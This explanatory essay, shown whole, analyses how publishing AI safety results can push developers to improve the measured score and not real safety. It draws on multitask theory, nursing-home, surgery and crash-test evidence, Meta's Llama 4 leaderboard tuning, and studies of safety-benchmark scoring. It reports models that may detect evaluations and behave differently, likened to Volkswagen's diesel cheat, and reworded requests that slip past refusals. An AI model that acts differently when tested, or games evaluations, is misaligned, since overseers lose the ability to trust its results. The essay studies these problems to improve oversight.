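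An AI developer that writes and grades its own tests resembles a government with an agency it controls. But in the model, the public can see how biased the agency behind a published report is, whereas readers of a system card often can't judge the developer's tests. If an independent body ran the tests, observers would get evidence about the real hazard without having to wait for a catastrophe, and a developer could depart from convention more easily because it could point to someone else's results. Maskin and Tirole add that such evaluators shouldn't depend on public approval, or they may pander too.

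Prat argues that people shouldn't see a decision before they can see its consequences. More than 30 countries have open-government codes, Prat notes, and all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. Sweden, for example, releases working papers only after the government has carried out the decision. SB 53 requires developers to publish risk summaries by the time they deploy a model, before anyone can know how well the safeguards will work. Publishing this early is probably right for the safeguards and test results, because a warning is of little use after the harm. The case for delay is stronger for the internal arguments behind a model's release. A developer could publish its committee's minutes a year later, when there is some record of misuse and a member who argued for an unusual safeguard might have been proved right.

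## When does a developer improve the published measure and not safety?

A developer that follows its own evidence about every safeguard may still have too few engineers to build them all, and only some of their work affects its published results. In the biology example, a better filter lowers the score of 3 in 100, but closer monitoring of accounts or tighter security for the weights does not change it. If outsiders reward a low score, managers have a reason to move engineers from monitoring to the filter, and the model could become more dangerous while its published result improves.

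Economists call this the *multitask problem*. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, but opponents thought they would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

A popular version of the opponents' view is *Goodhart's law*. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) states it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is only a rule of thumb and doesn't help anyone decide when a target does more harm than good, but a small version of the multitask model can help with that decision.

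### A model with two kinds of safeguard

Let *a* be the developer's effort on safeguards that its published results cover, and *b* its effort on safeguards they don't cover. Even without disclosure, the developer values each unit of either effort at 1, for reasons such as conscience or fear of a lawsuit. Disclosure adds a reward *w* for each unit of *a*, because observers think better of a developer with good results.

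Effort costs (*a*² + *b*²)/2 + *kab*, where *k* sets how much each kind of work raises the cost of the other. If *k* is 0, improving the filter has no effect on the cost of monitoring accounts. *k* might be positive because the same engineers do both.

An extra unit of measured effort brings in 1 + *w* and costs *a* + *kb*. An extra unit of unmeasured effort brings in 1 and costs *b* + *ka*. The developer keeps adding effort of each kind until the cost equals the gain:

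*a* + *kb* = 1 + *w*

*b* + *ka* = 1

Solving these two equations gives

*a* = (1 − *k* + *w*) / (1 − *k*²)

*b* = (1 − *k* − *kw*) / (1 − *k*²)

Each extra unit of *w* therefore raises *a* by 1/(1 − *k*²) and lowers *b* by *k*/(1 − *k*²). Let true safety be *a* + *Lb*, where *L* is the value of a unit of unmeasured effort compared with a unit of measured effort. As *w* rises, safety changes at the rate

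(1 − *Lk*) / (1 − *k*²)

The bottom of this fraction is positive as long as *k* is between −1 and 1, so disclosure does harm when *Lk* is greater than 1. With *k* = 0.5, that happens when unmeasured work is more than twice as valuable as measured work:

| Reward for measured work (*w*) | Measured effort (*a*) | Unmeasured effort (*b*) | Safety if *L* = 3 | Safety if *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
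| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

A reward of 0.5 doubles the measured effort and halves the unmeasured effort. Safety then falls from 2.67 to 2.33 if *L* is 3, but rises from 1.33 to 1.67 if *L* is 1. Someone who reads only the published result sees the same improvement in both cases.

Once the reward reaches 1, the developer has stopped all unmeasured work. It has no staff left to move off that work, so a bigger reward makes the model safer again, and at a reward of 1.67 safety returns to its starting level. But this recovery assumes that enough filtering can make up for having no monitoring or security.

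Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a harsher case, in which a job is worthless if the unmeasured part goes undone. A homeowner can reward a builder for finishing on time but can't measure attention to detail. If every hour spent on speed leaves one less for detail, any bonus for speed will lead the builder to neglect detail entirely, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. AI safeguards may be closer to this case, since even a perfect filter gives no protection once a thief has copied the model's weights.

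The harm also depends on the developer already caring about unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that many people do some good work without a bonus, and that this matters a great deal when they have several tasks. A developer with no motive of its own would put no effort into either kind of safeguard. Disclosure with a reward of 0.5 would raise its measured effort from 0 to 0.5 and leave its unmeasured effort at 0. The same rule could therefore improve safety at the most careless company while reducing it at a conscientious one.

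If *k* is negative, the two kinds of work help each other, and disclosure increases the effort put into both. For example, better records of what users ask might improve both the filter and the monitoring of accounts.

In these symbols, the best reward in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is proportional to 1 − *Lk*. When *Lk* is greater than 1, the formula gives a negative reward, which means penalizing good results. A developer could easily avoid the penalty by doing badly on purpose, so the best practical reward is none. A regulator can't freely set the reward to zero, because customers and journalists also reward good results.

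Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could give account monitoring its own staff and budget, so that the filter team doesn't draw on them to meet its deadlines. That would lower *k* among the engineers, but the managers who set both budgets would still have the same temptation.

### Moving effort to what is measured

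Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the model directly in a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*). When the workers could earn a bonus for quantity but not for quality, they produced more at the expense of quality.

American nursing homes are a closer comparison with AI developers, because their reward was the reputation they gained from published scores, which is much less direct than a bonus. In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing comparable scores for homes in six pilot states, and in November it extended the scheme to the whole country. The scores covered, for example, how many residents were bedridden or had bladder and bowel problems. Inspectors continued to check about 190 aspects of each home, many of which the scores didn't cover.

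*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that care in nursing homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the others. It found no evidence that the homes had cut spending on quality, which suggests that they were shifting effort from the other measures to the published ones.

Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, compared changes in the pilot states with changes elsewhere, using 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6%. The share who were bedridden also fell, but three other published measures showed no clear change. Inspectors recorded about 1.2 more violations per visit than the trend in other states would predict.

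The extra violations were in residents' quality of life and in administration. Unpublished aspects of medical care hardly changed. Lu tentatively suggests that work on the published measures also improved related care, which offset the loss of staff time. In the model's terms, *k* would be negative for some of that care and positive for the activities programme or the paperwork. If the same is true of AI, disclosing biology results might improve defences against chemical weapons but weaken something different, such as the security of model weights.

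Nonprofit homes responded the same way as profit-making ones. Those that relied more on donations were even more likely to get worse on unpublished measures. An organisation with a public mission, such as Anthropic, may therefore be no less likely than an ordinary company to improve the published measure and not safety.

Car makers' response to crash tests was milder. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. IIHS tested only the driver's side, because cars don't always carry a passenger. Most models did badly at first. By 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

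IIHS then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. Two models looked the same on both sides even with their bumper covers removed, but still did much worse on the passenger's side. Their makers had probably used thicker or stronger material on the driver's side.

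The same RAV4 did well on the passenger's side in an older test, which hits 40% of the car's front. IIHS explained that many models are sold worldwide, and testers in countries where drivers sit on the right run the older test on that side. Makers therefore had reason to protect both sides in the older test, but only IIHS ran the new one.

Passengers may have gained nothing while drivers gained a lot, as the model predicts when *k* is 0. This evidence doesn't show that passengers became less safe. IIHS had also encouraged automakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more car models quickly.

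IIHS began to rate the passenger's side in October 2017, and a car now needed at least an acceptable result to win the institute's highest award. Automotive Fleet's *10 Cars Excel in IIHS Passenger-Side Crash Test* (2017) reported that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars tested were rated good, the top rating. Its *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs were rated good, one marginal and one poor. These SUVs were different models from the seven in the 2016 study, so comparing the two groups gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

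Some carmakers had started improving passenger protection before the ratings began. The IIHS engineer Becky Mueller said of the 2016 results, "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Many of the cars had better passenger airbags, which seemed to Mueller to be designed for the new test and for another that the government was considering.

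Much the same thing then happened with the back seat. FenderBender's *Higher Standards Mean Fewer Crash Test Winners* explains that carmakers had improved structures, airbags and seat belts to do well in the older test, but applied many of the improvements only to the front. IIHS changed that test in 2022 to cover back-seat passengers, and about 60% of the 2025 models it tested have earned one of the top two ratings, according to ConsumerAffairs' *IIHS Safety Tests and Awards*.

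### Choosing easier cases

An organisation can also improve its result by changing which cases the result covers. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 3.6%. The next year the surgeon turns away 10 sicker patients and takes 10 healthier ones in their place. The death rate falls to 2.8%, although the surgeon is no more skilful. If the 10 patients turned away face a 20% risk of death without the operation, an average of two of them will die, instead of one with the operation.

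New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates in these report cards for how ill patients were, but doctors usually know more about a patient than a database records. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients for bypass surgery.

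*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided the bias that arises when hospitals choose whom to operate on. It followed all elderly Medicare patients with a new heart attack from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack. It compared trends in the two states with trends in the rest of the country, and measured how ill patients already were by their hospital use in the previous year.

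Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill by this measure, compared with bypass patients in other states. Heart-attack patients showed no such fall. A heart-attack patient's chance of bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%, but all of the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients became less likely to have angioplasty, a common alternative to bypass surgery.

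Deaths within a year of surgery fell by about 1 percentage point among bypass patients, so the report cards looked like a success when judged on those patients alone. Earlier research had found a similar fall and credited better care. But among all heart-attack patients, deaths rose by 0.45 points from a base of 33%, though this could be chance. The evidence of harm to sicker patients is stronger: compared with healthier patients, their rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points, and their rate of further heart attacks by about 0.5 points.

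Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did net harm, at least at first. Healthier patients gained a little from the extra surgery, but treating them cost more. The one clear benefit was that teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care, treated a larger share of the sickest patients.

This conclusion is limited because the data cover at most the first four years, and hospitals that invested in better surgery might have needed longer to show results. The two states could also have been changing for other reasons, although the harm to sicker patients remained when the researchers compared those states only with their neighbours or allowed for an earlier trend.

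Selection also seems to depend on what the authorities count. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital couldn't improve its figures just by refusing to operate. The study found no firm evidence of selection there, and heart failure after a heart attack fell by 0.6 percentage points compared with other states.

The evidence on selection in nursing homes is mixed. Lu found no significant change in how healthy residents were after the 2002 scheme. Cheng (2025) studied the later star ratings in *Barriers to Choosing High-Quality Healthcare Providers* and found that California homes, which were already choosing residents selectively, changed both their selection and their spending on quality after the ratings began.

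An AI developer can choose what it is measured on more easily than a surgeon can, because it usually writes its own test. It can leave the kinds of request that its filter handles badly out of the test, without turning any customer away. This leaves the public no worse off than before, unless someone relies on the result.

### Improving the reading

A car maker can lower its official carbon rating by building an engine that burns less fuel, or by finding ways to make an unchanged car burn less in the laboratory than on the road. Reynaert and Sallee (2021) examined carbon ratings in the European Union and found "startling increases in gaming". According to the working-paper version, the increases followed aggressive reforms of the rules, so makers distorted the ratings more once more depended on them.

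Competition adds to this pressure. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a policy that rewards low ratings roughly triples what a single carmaker gains from gaming when all the others are honest. An AI developer could face a similar temptation if it believes its rivals report honestly, and may feel forced to game its own results if it suspects they are gaming theirs.

Organisations that report their own figures can misreport them. Ody-Brasier writes in *Under pressure*, a study of inaccurate self-reporting, that nursing homes at risk of losing a star tended to report more staff after the government raised the number of nursing hours needed for a given star rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test. The AI equivalent would be to train a model on the test requests.

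A subtler method is to improve safeguards only during an evaluation. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes responded strongly to a central quality inspection by improving several core aspects of care, but nearly all of the improvement ended as soon as the inspection was over. Care really was better while inspectors were there, so they could have measured it perfectly and still learned little about an ordinary week. A developer could run its most expensive filter during an evaluation and a cheaper one afterwards.

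The model can account for manipulation if each unit of measured effort adds only *g* units of real safety, where *g* is between 0 and 1. Disclosure then changes safety at the rate (*g* − *Lk*)/(1 − *k*²). With *k* = 0.5 and *L* = 1, disclosure improves safety when all of the measured effort is real, but reduces it when less than half is. Even if *k* is 0 and nobody moves away from useful work, a misleading result can do damage, for instance if it leads a hospital to trust an AI model with sensitive data.

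### When are the gains worth the losses?

Developers might still do more good by improving the safeguards that are tested than harm by neglecting the rest, and several of these cases support that view. The cases therefore don't show that measurement is usually a mistake.

The crash tests are the best example of a published measure that still tracked safety after being a target for years, so Goodhart's law is too strong here. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reports that two-thirds of 2017 models earned a good rating on the driver's side, after most had done badly five years earlier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

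Nursing-home ratings also kept some value. Chen and Dillender think the ratings are unlikely to reflect how good a home is in absolute terms, but found that they still predict which homes are better than others. If every developer games a test to the same extent, a customer can still use the results to choose between developers, but a regulator can't use them to tell whether a model is safe enough to release, because that depends on the model's absolute level of safety.

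Lu also views disclosure more favourably than the findings on unpublished care might suggest. According to a footnote in the companion paper, readers should not conclude that overall quality fell, because the published measures may be the ones that matter most to residents' health. In 2023 Lu told a Senate committee about both selection and neglect of unpublished care (*Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*), but still judged that disclosure had been effective in getting homes to meet and exceed minimum standards.

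Reynaert and Sallee find that car buyers gained when makers gamed carbon ratings. Gaming a rating is cheaper than building a cleaner engine, and makers passed part of the saving on through lower prices. For many of the values they tried, buyers' gain from lower prices was about ten times their loss from choosing the wrong car. But carbon ratings exist to limit harm to other people, and the buyers' gain doesn't include that harm. An AI developer's customers might also benefit if it spent less on safeguards and charged them less, while the possible victims of a misused model got nothing in return.

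To tell whether disclosure has made a model safer overall, an observer would need to know how much of the published improvement is real (*g*), how much unmeasured work the developer gave up for it (*k*), and how much that work mattered (*L*). Suppose a developer moves two engineers from protecting the weights to improving its filter, and the filter cuts the expected harm from misuse from 10 units to 6. If weaker security raises the expected harm from theft from 5 to 8, the total falls from 15 to 14 and the move was worthwhile. If it raises the harm from theft to 10, the total is 16 and the public is worse off, although the published result is the same in both cases.

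Researchers could answer these questions in other industries only because someone had collected information beyond the published measure. Lu had the inspectors' 190 checks, Dranove and colleagues had records of patients who never had surgery, and IIHS could crash-test the other side of the car. In surgery, the researchers could also measure both gains and losses by patients' health, so they could judge the scheme as a whole.

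Even with several measures, it can be unclear whether a real improvement has occurred. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that official data on violations, staffing and clinical results all suggested that nursing homes were getting better, while complaints per home had risen by 21%. Homes might have neglected things that only residents and their families notice, or people might have become more willing to complain. GAO recommended regular audits of homes' self-reported data.

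For AI, an outside institute could estimate *g* by attacking the safeguards itself, and *k* by tracking a safeguard that developers don't publish results for. It would need a measurement from before disclosure began. AISI found that one model was much better protected against biological misuse than against other harmful requests, but this finding comes from a single point in time, so it can't show whether the weaker safeguards had been getting worse.

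*L* is likely to be the hardest to estimate. IIHS knew that more than 1,600 front-seat passengers had died in frontal crashes in 2014, so it could judge how much the untested side mattered. Nobody has a comparable count for stolen weights or AI-assisted weapons. A regulator could keep *L* low by measuring whatever matters most, but the most important safeguards may also be the hardest to score. Counting refusals to 100 requests is much easier than grading a company's defences against a foreign intelligence service.

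Regulators can also widen the measure once they find a gap, as IIHS did with the passenger's side and the back seat. IIHS took five years to go from testing one side of the car to rating both. An AI developer would probably replace its models many times in that period.

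## Have AI developers tuned their models or tests to the results they publish?

Meta is the clearest example of an AI developer tuning for a published result. It did so for a leaderboard that measures how much people like a model's answers. The evidence on safety tests is weaker. Researchers have shown that a safety score can change a great deal while the model stays the same, but they haven't found a developer exploiting this.

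### Meta and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it ranked second on the site's leaderboard. But the version ranked there differed from the one developers could download, as TechCrunch reported in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*.

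In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had entered a "customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the ordinary version, which ranked below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's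 whole generative-AI group. These consequences for staff came only after outsiders had noticed the difference.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had tested 10 on the main leaderboard. A developer could release the version that scored best, while the other scores stayed private.

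This helps a developer even if all its versions are equally good, because scores depend partly on luck. Luck typically moves a new model's Chatbot Arena score by roughly 10 points in either direction, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

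LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two identical models' scores were within the margin of error. They were, but a developer that picks its highest score takes advantage of this kind of chance difference.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena says the simulated numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimates that the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product.

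LMArena also says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that finding the best one is good for users. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply ignored the main problem, developers' strong incentive to enter dozens of versions and publish only the best score.

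LMArena's defence works if the developer releases the version that won. It doesn't apply to Maverick, because people who downloaded the model got a different version.

Singh and colleagues also showed how much training can raise a result of this kind. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the real leaderboard. Even so, the model improved far more on ArenaHard than on other tasks, where the added data brought little benefit.

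The Llama 4 case shows that a leading developer was willing to submit a special version of its model for ranking when a high rank would bring publicity. It provides no evidence about Meta's safety results. A developer might be more careful with safety results, since California can now penalise materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A developer could also improve a published safety result by choosing the version of a model that happened to score best. Suppose ten versions each give harmful help on 5% of dangerous requests, and the developer tests each on a different set of 100. The lowest of the ten results will be about 2 in 100 on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes its result, nobody has lied, but the model is no safer than the other nine. Testing it again on new requests would give 5 in 100 on average.

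### One set of answers, scored five ways

A developer can also change a safety result by changing how it grades the answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the grading method affects results on five popular safety benchmarks. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to agree.

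Each benchmark has a set of requests and a scorer, which is an AI model with instructions for judging whether an answer is unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired each of five sets of requests with each of five scorers and ran all 25 combinations on 13 openly available models. Four were ordinary chatbots, three had been altered to remove their refusals, and six were versions that other people had trained further, for example on finance or medicine. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers graded that answer.

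For the requests from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the results were:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers graded unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Serious breach of a usage policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

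The same answers therefore look eight times as dangerous under one scorer as under another. Across the experiment, changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the requests did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). This was true of only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small.

The choice of benchmark had less effect on which models ranked best and worst. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest in every combination, but a model adapted for finance moved across nine places in the ranking of 13. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement), but hardly agreed on privacy, at 0.29.

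These were mostly small models, and the benchmarks don't focus on the biological and hacking dangers that matter most for catastrophic risk. But leading models' scores also depend on the test method. Gringras (2026) tested six of them in *Safety Under Scaffolding* and found that replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. One model scored 90% on a test of social bias with the answer options shown and 99% without them. Part of that gap comes from the grading, because Gringras had to grade open-ended answers differently.

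Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 leave developers a lot of freedom to choose requests, scorers, thresholds and what to report. They didn't study whether developers use that freedom to make their models look better.

### Do models do worse on requests they haven't seen?

If a developer has tuned a model to a public test, the model should do worse on new requests that are equally hard. Several studies have found such a drop, but it is difficult to make sure that the new requests are equally hard.

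*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports the largest drop in safety. Across ten models, unsafe answers rose from about 4% on one public set to 88% on reworded versions. Golchin and Wetter designed the new wording to avoid triggering refusals, so the comparison is closer to an attack than to a fair retest. A model might have failed just as badly even if its developer had never seen the public set.

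In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters that developers can place in front of a model. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on public requests, classifying 91.0% correctly, but it classified only 33.8% of 145 new requests correctly. An IBM filter's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 49.7%, so a customer choosing between the two by public score would have picked the one that did worse on new requests.

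Young suspects that some filters had been trained on the public requests but says he can't prove it. His own requests were also subtler, often presenting a harmful aim as ordinary business or research, so they would probably have been harder for any filter to catch.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. It replaced the English requests in a 2024 safety benchmark with new ones in the same categories of harm, and used the same AI judge to grade 14 models on both sets. Scores run from 0 for full compliance with harmful requests to 1 for refusing them all. The average score was only 0.06 lower on the new requests. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2 from 0.81 to 0.62, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.90 to 0.91.

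The new requests were meant to be more realistic, so some of the drop may come from their style. Llama 3 8B, one of the 14 models, offers a rough check. Meta released it in April 2024, before the original benchmark came out, so it can't have been trained on those requests, yet its score also fell by 0.09. If the new requests are that much harder, another 0.11 of DeepSeek's drop is still unexplained. This is weak evidence because it relies on one model, and the later Llama 3.3 70B improved by 0.03.

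GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets because their developers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. New wording didn't get any requests past the filters. But a filter that blocked everything would also score 1.00, so the result means little without a count of the harmless requests these filters block.

Rewording test requests can make a model look safer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested seven models on more than 170,000 translated requests based on the benchmark HarmBench. In six of the seven, paraphrases produced fewer harmful answers than the main wording, although they had produced more on a different benchmark. However, three of the models answered at least one variant of every request they had refused in its original form. An attacker who can try many variants may therefore succeed even when the average variant is no more likely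 to work than the original.

These studies give reason to doubt that a good score on a public test predicts how a model will handle new requests. They don't show that any developer tuned its model to the test, and the average drop was smallest in the fairest comparison.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A developer can improve some safety results just by building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

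| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three sets) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or hacking (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked general ability. A company that trains a larger model will probably score higher on two of these, ETHICS and TruthfulQA, without doing any safety work, and can publish the higher scores as progress on safety. The researchers call this *safetywashing*.

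Ren and colleagues give an example from Google DeepMind. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes some questions whose answers are stated in the text. Its designers meant these as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that reveal bias, and scores on them correlate closely with capability (0.77). Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety result. Ren and colleagues treat this as a mistake, and nothing they report suggests that it was deliberate.

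Safetywashing is less of a worry for tests like the one in the biology example. More capable models know more that could help someone make a weapon, so their pre-mitigation results tend to get worse. AISI also found that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable.

More recent work has cast doubt on combining safety tests into one score. Gringras estimated how reliably an average of four safety benchmarks distinguishes between models, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The estimate was 0.25, but with so few benchmarks and models the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88. He concludes that such an average shouldn't decide whether a developer releases a model.

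### Innocent explanations, and how to check them

A gap between published results and real safety can arise without anyone intending it. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and warn that the cause can't be inferred from such a gap alone. To tell deliberate tuning from accident, an investigator usually needs to know what the developer did and when.

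**Public tests can end up in the training data.** Developers train models on text from across the web, including the requests in published safety tests. Comparing the model with one that is older than the test, as with Llama 3 8B above, can suggest whether this has happened, but not whether the developer intended it. To judge intent, an auditor would need the training data and the records of how staff prepared it. If staff searched for well-known test requests and removed them, any that remained are probably there by accident. If the data contains hundreds of the requests, each paired with a model refusal, someone probably added them deliberately. Even then, the developer may have wanted good examples of what to refuse, in which case the fault lies in publishing the score as if the requests were new to the model.

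**A safety team can tune a model to its own test without meaning to.** The team might run the same 100 requests every week and work on whichever ones the model gets wrong. This is a small version of the multitask problem, in which people put their effort into what is measured, and the team may sincerely believe that the model is getting safer. To check, the developer could keep a second set of 100 requests, written in the same way, which the team never sees. Suppose harmful answers fall from 20 to 3 on the familiar set and from 20 to 8 on the hidden one. Then 12 of the 17 points of improvement carry over to new requests, so about 70% of the published gain is real. None of this is dishonest, but the developer would be misleading readers if it knew about the 8 and published only the 3.

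**The choice of test settings can help one model and hurt another.** These settings include the scorer, the answer format and the number of attempts at each request. A team may choose them because they are cheap or because last year's report used them. When Gringras had the models work through a system that splits a task into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17 points lower on a test of flattery and Llama 4 scored 19 points higher.

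An outsider with the model's answers could regrade them with every reasonable scorer and see where the published result falls. A series of flattering choices might be evidence of tuning, though a single one proves little. Suppose a developer could reasonably use any of four scorers, and each of its last five system cards used whichever one made that model look safest. If it had chosen at random each time, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. That calculation wouldn't apply if the developer had used the same scorer throughout, since it might just have wanted comparable results. A developer can avoid suspicion by publishing its settings before it runs the test.

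A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, even if its developer does not intend it to. This makes any disclosed score less informative. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen diesel cars that switched to a low-emission mode during official tests.

### Have disclosure rules caused any tuning?

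No study shows that a duty to disclose safety results led an AI developer to tune its models or tests. Meta released its Llama 4 models months before SB 53 became law, and no law required it to join the leaderboard where it was competing for attention. Ordinary competition is enough to explain why it tuned a model for that leaderboard.

Ren and colleagues say companies are particularly likely to present general progress as safety progress when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. This is plausible, but they give no data to support it. The comparisons of public and unseen requests don't show whether it is true either, because each tested its models at one point in time and none examined whether the gap in results grew after disclosure became compulsory.

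Researchers could look for that growth by comparing large and smaller developers before and after SB 53 took effect, as they could for safeguards, but the small number of companies would again make the result uncertain. The comparison would also detect only tuning to public tests. SB 53 doesn't require developers to use public tests, so a company that wanted a better figure could write an easier test and keep the test's requests private.

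## Do disclosure duties lead developers to test less or report selectively?

A developer that dislikes its pre-mitigation score of 60 out of 100 can leave the score out of the system card, or never test the model without safeguards, instead of tuning the model or writing an easier test. Economists have long argued that hiding the score shouldn't work, because readers will assume the worst. They have also argued that forcing the developer to publish its results could make it stop testing.

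### Why silence should give bad news away

Suppose a hospital would pay $90,000 a year for an AI model with strong safeguards, $40,000 for one with middling safeguards and $20,000 for one with weak safeguards. A third of developers have each kind of model. Each developer has tested its model and knows the result. It can publish the result for free or say nothing, but it can't lie.

If no developer published its result, the hospital would pay the average, $50,000. A developer with strong safeguards would do better by publishing and collecting $90,000. The hospital would then know that a silent developer had middling or weak safeguards, and would offer it only $30,000. The middling developer would therefore gain by publishing too and collecting $40,000. Only the weak developer would stay silent, so the hospital would know its safeguards were weak and pay it $20,000.

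Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both set out the argument in 1981. If it held for AI, a disclosure law would add very little, since customers could work out every result without one.

### When silence protects a developer

Unravelling needs several conditions, and the hospital example shows what happens when each one fails:

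| What changes | Who hides a result | What the hospital pays a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weak only | $20,000 |
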